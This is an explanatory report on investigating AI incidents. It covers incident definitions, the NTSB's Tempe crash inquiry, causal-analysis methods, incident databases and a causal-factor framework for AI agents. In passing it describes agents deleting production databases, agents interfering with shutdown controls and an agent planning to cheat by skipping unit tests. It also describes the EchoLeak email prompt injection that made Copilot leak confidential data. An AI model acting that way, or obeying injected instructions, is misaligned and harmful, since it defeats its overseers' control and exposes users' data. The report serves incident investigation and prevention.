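# How AI incidents are investigated, and what is missing when no formal investigation takes place

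## What does it mean to investigate an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. For example, a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a benefits algorithm cuts off people who qualify, or a software agent with access to a company's servers deletes the wrong files. Investigating an incident means establishing what happened, what the system did and why, and which people or organisations could have prevented it. Aviation and the chemical industry have done comparable work for decades, with trained staff and settled methods. AI has little of this yet, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of "incident" had emerged by July 2025.

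### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published an influential definition of an AI incident. Its *Name it to tame it* defines one as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The definition covers four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, the paper behind these definitions, Perset and Aranda (2024) describe an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and they class near misses, events that could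 have caused harm but did not, as hazards. They otherwise interpret harm broadly, including psychological injury, damaged reputations and financial loss. They also include harm from development alone, as when a company infringes copyright by training a model on protected material.

The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, define an incident loosely, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, they can list an event before anyone has confirmed the facts. They use a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the database's launch, a backlog had built up of submissions that did not meet the criteria for an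 incident.

A fatal crash shows how the two definitions differ. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Her death makes the event an incident under both definitions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash and concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact. If the driver had looked up and braked in time, the software would have made the same errors, but nobody would have been hurt. The AI Incident Database could still list that event as an incident, while under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard.

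In one classification of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that most policy definitions of an incident, including the one in the EU's AI Act, require that harm has actually happened. They observe that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also note that the definitions don't settle whether one model that harms many people through many separate deployments has caused one incident or hundreds.

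### Reporting, classifying, analysing and investigating

Four activities follow an incident, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Reporting an incident means telling someone that it happened. The report may come from the company, a user, a journalist or the person harmed. Automated monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also find no agreement on whether a report should give enough detail for someone to work out the causes or simply flag an event that deserves a closer look.

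Classifying means sorting reported events into categories by the kind of harm or the kind of failure. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies that annotators had applied to them in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Categories make it possible to compare and count events, but a label is only as reliable as the account it is based on, and the AI Incident Database does not independently determine whether every factual claim in its sources is true.

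Causal analysis aims to explain why the event happened. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) distinguishes causal factors, the direct causes of one incident, from root causes, the weaknesses in management and systems that produce whole categories of incident. It also describes three levels of effort, in which a company formally investigates serious events with root cause analysis, does a shorter "apparent cause" analysis of lesser ones, and only logs the data and watches for trends for the rest. An analyst can do causal analysis on facts that nobody has checked. Sidhu and colleagues describe work by Mylius (2024), who used language models to infer candidate causes of AI incidents from written incident reports. These causes are hypotheses, and if a report is wrong about what the system did, the hypotheses based on it will contain the same mistake.

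Investigating means establishing the facts that the other three activities rely on. Investigators secure records, interview people, test equipment and reconstruct the sequence of events. AIChE advises them to work near the scene, because remote investigations are rarely effective. For an AI system, much of the scene is data on somebody's computers, so working near it means having access to those computers.

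Investigations also differ in purpose. AIChE's *Getting Incident Investigations Right* (2020) distinguishes safety investigations, which aim to prevent a repeat, from criminal investigations, which aim to determine whether someone committed a crime, and regulatory ones, which aim to determine whether an organisation complied with the rules. AIChE warns that when a plant uses its investigations to assign blame, the resulting recommendations tend to be ineffective.

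Several parties may each hold part of the evidence. The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, builds the model or system. The deployer sets up and runs a particular system. A model vendor serves a model over the internet and logs the calls against a customer's account. The user gives the system a task, and the affected person bears the harm, often without having dealt with any of the others. One organisation can fill several of these roles. In Tempe, Uber had both developed the driving software and put it on the road. The roles are more easily split with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through tools such as a browser or an email account. One company may train the model, another may serve it, and a private individual may run the agent.

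### The Tempe inquiry

The NTSB's inquiry into the Tempe crash is a useful benchmark because investigators could reconstruct both the software's decisions and the company's. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system. An employee, whom the NTSB calls the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The SUV hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk.

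ATG gave investigators a comprehensive dataset covering the vehicle's 39 minutes on public roads and a playback of what its sensors had detected. The NTSB used these to build a timeline of how the system had classified the pedestrian and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Static |
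| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between static and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road in good time, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. Although she was walking steadily, each change made the software treat her as a new object with no past movement. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

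The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. ATG had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking within its set limit of 7 metres per second squared could prevent the collision altogether. That was no longer possible, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

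Investigators checked the driver's statements against several independent records. She told them her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status. The tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Records that Tempe police obtained from streaming companies showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. Video from an inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads.

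The forward-facing camera's video alone would have misled investigators, because the pedestrian appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that no driver could have seen her sooner. Four nights after the crash, police put an officer in similar dark clothing, with a bicycle, on the pedestrian's likely path and drove the same SUV slowly towards the spot. The officer driving could see the stand-in from 637 feet before the impact point. NTSB staff who attended concluded that the street lighting would have let the safety driver detect the pedestrian's movements.

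Volvo and ATG each ran simulations to examine what might have prevented the death. ATG's software switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it took control of the SUV, partly because the two radar systems used the same frequencies. Volvo modelled 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system active; the SUV avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. ATG ran the crash through a later version of its software and reported that the vehicle would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Both results deserve some caution because each company was testing its own product and Volvo's model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

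The organisational findings cover the months before the crash. In autumn 2017 ATG had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its managers could review the inward-facing video but seldom did, even though such reviews had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, as contributing causes. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

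### Four ways to model the causes

Safety engineers have several methods for inferring causes from facts like these, and the choice of method affects which cause gets the most attention.

Root cause analysis works backwards from an incident by repeatedly asking "why". The driver did not brake because she was looking at her phone. Nobody had corrected the habit because managers rarely checked the video, and they rarely checked because no one at the company had safety as their sole job. The method is simple and leads towards something a company can change. Its weakness is that the result depends on which branch the analyst follows and where they stop. An analyst who starts from the software's discarded tracking history would reach a quite different conclusion.

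A fault tree makes the branches explicit. The analyst puts the harmful event at the top and breaks it down into the conditions that produce it, joined by AND gates (all must hold) or OR gates (any one is enough). Given a pedestrian in the SUV's path, the Tempe collision needed three things together: ATG's software failed to brake in time (A), Volvo's emergency braking did not act (B) and the driver did not intervene (C). If the three were independent, the probability of a collision would be

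P(collision) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C).

With an illustrative failure rate of 1 in 100 for each, the probability that all three fail is one in a million. But engaging ATG's system disabled Volvo's, so P(B) was 1 and the probability rises to 1 in 10,000. C was not independent either, because a driver who has seen the software work for weeks monitors it less closely. The tree shows how much removing a safeguard raises the risk, provided that the analyst notices such dependencies.

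The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) came out of military aviation. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann built it on the psychologist James Reason's idea that an operator's error usually has older weaknesses in the organisation behind it. Investigators look for causes at four levels:

- unsafe acts, here the driver's long glances at her phone;
- preconditions for unsafe acts, such as automation complacency and a monotonous task done alone;
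- unsafe supervision, such as leaving the video unreviewed;
- organisational influences, such as the missing safety division and the decision to halve the crews.

HFACS stops an inquiry from ending with the person nearest the accident, but it assumes that a human committed the unsafe act. The software's misclassifications have no natural place at the lowest level, and anyone applying the scheme to an AI agent has to decide what counts as an "act" or an "error" by a machine.

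Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes accidents to missing or unenforced safety constraints rather than to chains of errors. In her systems approach, people, software and institutions enforce these constraints on one another through commands and feedback, and an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. The Tempe crash fits this description closely, since the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip and withheld emergency braking as designed. An analyst using Leveson's method would ask why no part of the design required the vehicle to slow for a person crossing mid-block, why information from the inward-facing camera rarely reached anyone who could act on it, and why neither the state nor the federal regulator required a safety plan before testing.

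A systems analysis this broad identifies many failed constraints without an obvious ranking, while a body like the NTSB has to state a probable cause. In its Tempe report, the NTSB gave a distracted driver as the probable cause, but also listed contributing causes that a systems analyst would recognise. In a concurring statement, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg refused to call the event an accident, arguing that everything about it except the exact time and place had been predictable.

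### What a formal investigation needs

None of these methods can supply facts that an investigator failed to collect. The Tempe inquiry had them because five conditions held.

- A mandate. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate transport accidents and determine their probable cause. Federal law lets it subpoena witnesses and records, ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and inspect the vehicle and the scene. The Board does not assign blame, and no one may use its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to hold back.
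- A known deployer. The SUV came to rest 189 feet past the point of impact with an ATG employee in the driver's seat, and her supervisor came to the scene. Nobody had to work out whose system it was.
- Preserved evidence. Volvo's factory-fitted control modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and nothing about how ATG's software had classified the pedestrian. That sequence survived because ATG recorded its test drives in detail for development. Other evidence was lost for good: ATG did not enforce its own rule on drug tests after a crash, so no one ever tested the driver.
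- Expertise. The NTSB sent specialists in highways, vehicles, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders, and a dedicated group produced the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Volvo, ATG and Arizona's transport department took part as formal parties. They brought knowledge the agency lacked, and an interest in the outcome.
- Someone to receive the recommendations. The NTSB cannot order changes. It addressed six recommendations to ATG, Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The NTSB (2019) asked the regulator to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) did so on 6 March. ATG had by then restored the second crew member and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on during tests. Arizona, the NTSB found, had still not set up a safety-focused approval process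 for such testing 20 months after the crash.

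## What do AI incident databases and reporting frameworks record?

Nobody investigates most AI incidents the way the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash. The main public record is usually a database entry that volunteers, editors or software compiled from news stories and other published documents. Researchers and policymakers use these entries to study what goes wrong with AI systems and why. The entries are fairly good evidence of what went wrong, but they seldom contain enough information to establish the cause.

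### How the main collections are built

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented the AI Incident Database as a way for companies to learn "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system". For example, a product manager planning a recommender system for children could look up the case in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos.

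McGregor borrowed from two existing systems. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list numbers publicly disclosed software flaws so that people can refer to each one in the same way. The US aviation database stores flight data alongside the findings of expert investigations.

The AI Incident Database works much like the CVE list. Anyone can submit a link to a public report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. All reports on the same incident share a number. Incident 3, for instance, included 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. McGregor wanted several reports for each incident because people often disagree about what happened, as they did about how much technology and human error contributed to those crashes.

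The AI Incident Database resembles the aviation database less closely. Aviation investigators finish their work before their report enters the database. The AI Incident Database's editors, as Paeth and colleagues explain, rely mainly on media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, which are often not based on an investigation.

Each entry in the AI Incident Database has a short description, the names of its editors, a date, a list of reports and a sentence in a standard form: "Alleged: [developer] developed an AI system deployed by [deployer], which harmed [affected parties]." Editors can leave a party unidentified, as they did with the deployer in *Incident 1373*. They group later events with the same causes, harms and system under the original incident as "variants", even if no outside publication has reported them. Because matching new reports to old entries takes effort,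 *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a tool that retrieves the incidents closest in meaning to a new report.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to detect incidents and hazards in news articles instead of collecting submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and the monitor searches these groups. Users can filter the results by country, industry, type of harm, affected group, and the system's task and degree of autonomy, but not by cause or deployer.

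The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) resembles the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes both as collections drawn mostly from news and trade media, with public submissions and editorial review. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so it does not cover harms that a company keeps quiet.

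Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run a tracker that reuses the AI Incident Database's reports. According to MIT's *Incident timeline*, a language-model pipeline run by the company Arcola AI has classified every incident in the database by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act. Because MIT's entry for an event is based on the same reports as the database's, it adds no independent confirmation.

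Several newer collections cover only AI agents. The smallest is the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. It covers events such as unauthorised deletions, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and agents interfering with shutdown controls, the technology news site ITWeb reported in October 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers the same years with many more records, partly because it also includes attacks that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone, which it labels "demonstrated" to separate them from realised harm. One describes a crafted email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), AI agents searched the web for incidents and a screener decided which qualified. A further check against the sources removed nine of the 253 incidents found, two because they conflicted with their sources and seven because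 they remained unconfirmed.

The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows the newest incident and report numbers, which indicate the database's approximate size. The available figure for the OECD monitor is second-hand and comes from Globaia's *Real-world incident record*.

| Collection | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1697, report numbers up to 7977 | September 2026 | AI Incident Database |
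| OECD monitor | Over 14,000 entries | June 2026 | Globaia |
| AIAAIC | Hundreds of incidents | May 2025 | Richards and colleagues |
| MIT tracker | Same incidents as the AI Incident Database | 2026 | MIT |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records | September 2026 | *The Agent Incident Registry* |
| Replication of Agentic Security Events | 244 verified incidents | October 2026 | *Replication of Agentic Security Events* |
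| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 incidents | October 2026 | ITWeb |

These totals are hard to compare because the collections count different things. Globaia also says the AI Incident Database has over 5,000 entries, which fits its number of reports but is far more than its number of incidents. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) describes downloading all 874 incidents in the database on 13 January 2025. Assuming few incident ID numbers have gone unused, the number of incidents has nearly doubled since then.

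### Sorting incidents by harm and by cause

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies that outside groups can apply to its entries. Some classify incidents by the harm they caused and others by why they happened.

Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. An annotator reads the reports and records what the system was for (such as recognising faces), what technology it used (such as a transformer, a common type of neural network) and what technical failure led to the harm. The annotator marks each answer "known" or "potential", depending on how well the reports support it. They also copy the relevant passage and explain their reasoning, so that someone else can check the label and upgrade or downgrade it when new information appears.

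This taxonomy covers only technical failures, so it is of little use for classifying deepfakes and other cases in which a system did what its user wanted. For example, one of the AI Incident Database's newest entries in September 2026 concerned a police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The harm came from the officer's misuse of the system rather than from a technical failure.

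The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a harm taxonomy that separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of someone's rights. It also distinguishes actual harm from near misses and issues. Paeth and colleagues found that refining the definitions and adding questions made annotators' answers more consistent, but annotators still disagreed, partly because their cultural and personal experience influenced their answers. Intangible harm is especially hard to classify because annotators often can't tell whether it definitely occurred or only might have.

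MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the harm), intent (whether the outcome was intentional) and timing (whether the cause arose before or after deployment). The fields fit almost any incident, but they describe the circumstances of a failure more than its mechanism. They also require a lot of judgement, as the Tempe crash shows. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, which suggests a human entity, but the software's misclassifications suggest an AI one. The timing is also debatable, because the SUV was a test vehicle on a public road.

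MIT's *Incident overview* reports that the pipeline tagged about half of all incidents as intentionally caused and only 2% as pre-deployment. Journalists usually learn of a failure after a product is in use, and their stories may never mention a flaw introduced in training, so the 2% figure doesn't mean that design and training rarely contribute to harm.

### What reporting forms ask for

Database editors work from public information, while reporting frameworks are meant to specify what someone with inside knowledge should disclose. The OECD published a common framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, intended as a benchmark for different countries and industries. That year, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed components for a mandatory reporting system in a report for CSET. These cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations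 affected, and the context. Sidhu and colleagues compare both proposals with a reporting template from the European Commission. The table below lists the fields on causes in each of the three, and the fields that an outsider would struggle to fill in.

| Proposal | Questions about causes | Information usually held by the developer or deployer |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; failures in the data, model or system | Usage rights, level of autonomy, interaction with other AI systems |
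| Dixon and Frase | Detailed categories of cause from the first report | System cards, model cards and datasheets, which document how a system was built and tested |
| European Commission | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes left to the final report | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions |

The family of the pedestrian in Tempe could have filled in the date, place and harm, but not the software version or how much of the driving the system was supposed to do. The Commission's template relies most heavily on a named organisation, because a serial number or database number is useful only once someone has identified the product. Dixon and Frase's technical documents may be public, but the person reporting still has to know which model was involved. Anyone who saw only the result would also find it difficult to answer the OECD's questions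 about autonomy and interacting systems.

Dixon and Frase argue for compulsory reporting of all incidents, including near misses, whatever their severity. In earlier work they also supported voluntary reports from members of the public, researchers and journalists. Sidhu and colleagues find little research on how to help people without technical knowledge make such reports.

A reporter who ticks "human error" as the cause of an incident is giving an opinion, and if the reporter is the company that built the system, that answer benefits the company. The Commission partly allows for this in its two-stage design by asking only for a likely cause at the start. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may still produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

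### Can a record establish a cause?

The AI Incident Database includes an entry on Luda, a South Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The entry's failure label is "distributional bias", which broadly means that the system learned from skewed data. This explanation is plausible and gives other chatbot developers a useful pointer, but readers cannot tell from the label which data was skewed, how the developer had filtered it, or whether a model trained on different data would have behaved better. They would need the training records and a way to test the model to find out.

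Car accidents pose a similar difficulty. Paeth and colleagues note that the database has many entries involving the same vehicle models and driving systems, although the triggers can differ. They contrast a car that brakes unexpectedly on a highway, such as a Tesla that allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel, with one that misidentifies a stop sign. As an example of misidentification, they cite Tesla's Autopilot mistaking the Moon for a yellow traffic light, though it isn't clear that this was a crash. An engineer would look for different faults in each case, but the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell such events apart, so editors may group them together.

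Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to an editor from information that is unattainable. If a company holds the system's logs but declines to publish them, a legal power to demand records could help. Logs that were never kept or were destroyed are unattainable even with that power. Their unattainable category also includes certainty about what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently, which a claim about causation requires.

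Much of the relevant information about AI agent incidents exists but stays private. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought, because contributions are voluntary. The AI security company Manifold examined the public disclosures for 59 agent incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The disclosures gave a full account of the root cause for only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version for only 12%. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, but a database editor relying on the same disclosures would face the same gaps.

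Some researchers have used language models to infer possible causes from the available text. Mylius arranged the inferred causes in fault trees like the one for Tempe. MIT's *Incident view* lists "possible causes identified by the model" for each incident. This approach is quick and may suggest an explanation that a human reader would miss.

Such a tree remains a hypothesis even when the report is accurate, because a model can draw only on what the reporter knew or on general information about how such systems fail. Eyewitnesses in Tempe could not have seen that Uber's software delayed braking by one second, so a tree drawn from their accounts would have lacked that branch. The tree's AND gates are also hypotheses, since each implies that removing any one condition would have prevented the harm. Volvo's simulations tested a claim of this kind for Tempe, but an analyst can't run a comparable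 test from a news story.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) shows how easily an unverified cause can enter a record. A coding agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The record's AI-generated summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", but the explanation of why the event was labelled an incident refers to the agent's "autonomous decision". The difference matters because a misunderstanding might call for clearer instructions, while a deliberate choice might call for tighter permissions. An investigator would need the agent's activity log to determine which occurred.

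Agreement between readers is reassuring only up to a point. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes a test in which a second language model labelled 72 incidents without seeing the original labels. It matched them on the root cause in 55 cases (76%) and on whether an attacker was present in 66 (92%). The paper also gives kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

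Kappa was 0.70 for root causes and 0.68 for attackers. These values imply chance agreement of roughly 21% and 74%, which explains why the attacker labels matched more often but had a slightly lower kappa. Both results suggest that the categories are usable, but they don't show that the labels are correct, since two readers of the same incomplete account can easily make the same mistake.

### The case for imperfect records

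McGregor designed the AI Incident Database to help people find similar failures before repeating them and to help researchers follow changes across many cases, not to settle the cause of each incident. A risk officer about to launch a translation feature would benefit from knowing that a mistranslated "good morning" once led to a man's arrest, even if nobody has established exactly why the software got it wrong.

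The variety of taxonomies is also deliberate. The database began at the Partnership on AI, whose board is split between companies and non-profits. Its members had failed to agree on whether to endorse a Google project to reduce bias in image recognition, because some questioned whether anyone should improve the technology for use on people. McGregor therefore left classification to outside groups, which could each apply their own scheme to the same incidents. Sidhu and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that taxonomies designed for different questions can coexist, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because they determine who has to report what.

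The drawback is incomplete coverage. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of them and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to 188. MIT's tracker covers every incident, but it relies on a language model to classify them.

Studying patterns requires less certainty about each incident, because random labelling errors partly cancel out in a large sample, although errors in the same direction do not. MIT's researchers report that the proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Some of that increase may come from journalists paying more attention to deepfakes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes its 14 themes as trends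 in media coverage rather than in incidents themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compiled a separate list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and says it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies never reported or never noticed.

Counts also depend on what editors treat as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Some of their children ended up in foster care. A chart of incidents per year would give this scandal the same weight as one car briefly mistaking the Moon for a traffic light. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that each family's experience could count as an incident, and that nobody can say precisely when the harm began or ended.

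Researchers can also base experiments on database entries. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* groups 199 of its verified incidents into 38 classes by setting and root cause. It describes 108 reconstructions based on 96 of those incidents, with at least one reconstruction in every class. Researchers can run an agent in a reconstruction to see whether it fails in the same way. If it does, they have shown that the suspected mechanism can produce the harm, though the original incident may still have had another cause.

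## How do causal-factor frameworks explain what an AI agent did?

Ezell and colleagues designed a framework for AI agents that pairs each possible cause of an incident with the records that could confirm it or rule it out. A failure label in an incident database gives a cause but no way to check it. The framework groups possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Like HFACS, it is based on the assumption that an error close to the harm usually has earlier causes.

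### Three kinds of cause

System factors are features of an agent that stay the same from one task to the next, so a single flaw can produce a whole class of incidents. Two of the four types arise in training. The first is training and feedback data, which may contain errors, private information or material planted by an attacker. The people who rate a model's answers may also favour agreeable ones over correct ones. The second is learning methods, the techniques developers use to adjust a model's parameters, which can make a model memorise sensitive text or reinforce unwanted behaviour.

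The other two types arise in deployment. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user types anything. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Scaffolding is the code that assembles the model's prompts, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. If that code leaves out some error messages, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because it lacks the information it needs.

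Contextual factors are specific to one use of the agent. The task may be vague, conflict with other instructions or come with too little time or money. A tool may break, contain a security flaw or give the agent more access than the job requires. The information the agent relies on may be missing, wrong or malicious. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up past orders before making recommendations. Its advice is usually accurate, but when the ordering system limits the number of requests, the agent falls back on generic suggestions. The agent is the same in both cases, so an investigator who examined only the model would find nothing wrong.

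Cognitive errors are the failures closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four stages, which they illustrate with a coding agent that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a web application:

- Observation: the agent overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it doesn't work out that subscriptions require code to bill customers repeatedly.
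- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made one carries less security risk.
- Action execution: it writes the code without proper error handling.

"Cognitive" here refers to flaws visible in the agent's outputs or behaviour. Ezell and colleagues do not claim that agents have human-like mental states.

The categories of causal factors overlap. For example, an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category helps them find a useful fix. This works well for preventing incidents but less well for assigning responsibility, because each party has a reason to prefer the category that implicates someone else. A system factor usually implicates the developer, and a contextual factor the deployer or user.

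### From factor to hypothesis

Each factor is a hypothesis until an investigator tests it by working out what the records would contain if the factor had contributed, and then checking them. Suppose a shopping agent buys a £900 laptop for a user whose limit was £500. If the user forgot to mention the limit, it will be missing from their prompt. If the scaffolding dropped it, the limit will appear in the user's prompt but not in the text that reached the model. If a web page contained an instruction to ignore limits, that instruction will appear in the page content the agent received. If all the inputs were correct, a cognitive error becomes more likely, and the reasoning text may show where the agent lost track of the limit.

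The table condenses the pairing of records and factors that Ezell and colleagues propose.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, logs of scaffolding components | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts, outside information such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning text, responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
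| System documentation, change logs, scaffolding code | Yes | No | No |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Investigators have to infer cognitive errors from an agent's reasoning text and behaviour, which system and contextual factors also influence. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small checks that show whether code works. But reasoning text does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

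A stronger test is reconstruction, in which an investigator reruns the same version of the agent with the same settings, changes one condition and sees whether the outcome changes. This requires access that usually only the developer can give. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work with the model on the developer's premises.

Even full access does not guarantee that investigators will find the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. OpenAI had its own training records, but it could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

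### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that could read a user's inbox. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot's language model would follow them and reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the malicious instructions arrive in material the agent reads rather than from the user. Researchers reported the problem and Microsoft fixed it.

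Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to the public information and get a partial answer. The system factor is that Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. The contextual factor is that an attacker could put text in an inbox Copilot had access to. The public information does not show why the defences failed, because the scaffolding's design is secret, and it gives little indication of which other emails would have worked.

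The cognitive error is also uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. The first error would call for clearer labels on where each piece of text comes from, while the second would call for training the model to rank the user's instructions above those in an email.

Three sets of records could help to decide:

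- activity logs showing the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the outputs, which could reveal whether the scaffolding had marked the email as untrusted;
- the model's reasoning text, which could show how it interpreted and prioritised the hidden instructions;
- documentation and change logs for the defences and the patch, which could show whether Microsoft had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked this form of attack.

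Engineers could also send the same email to the vulnerable version with a clear warning that its contents came from a stranger. The result would support the first explanation if the leak stopped and the second if it continued. Outsiders cannot run this test on their own because they don't have the old version or its scaffolding.

### Records for agents under attack

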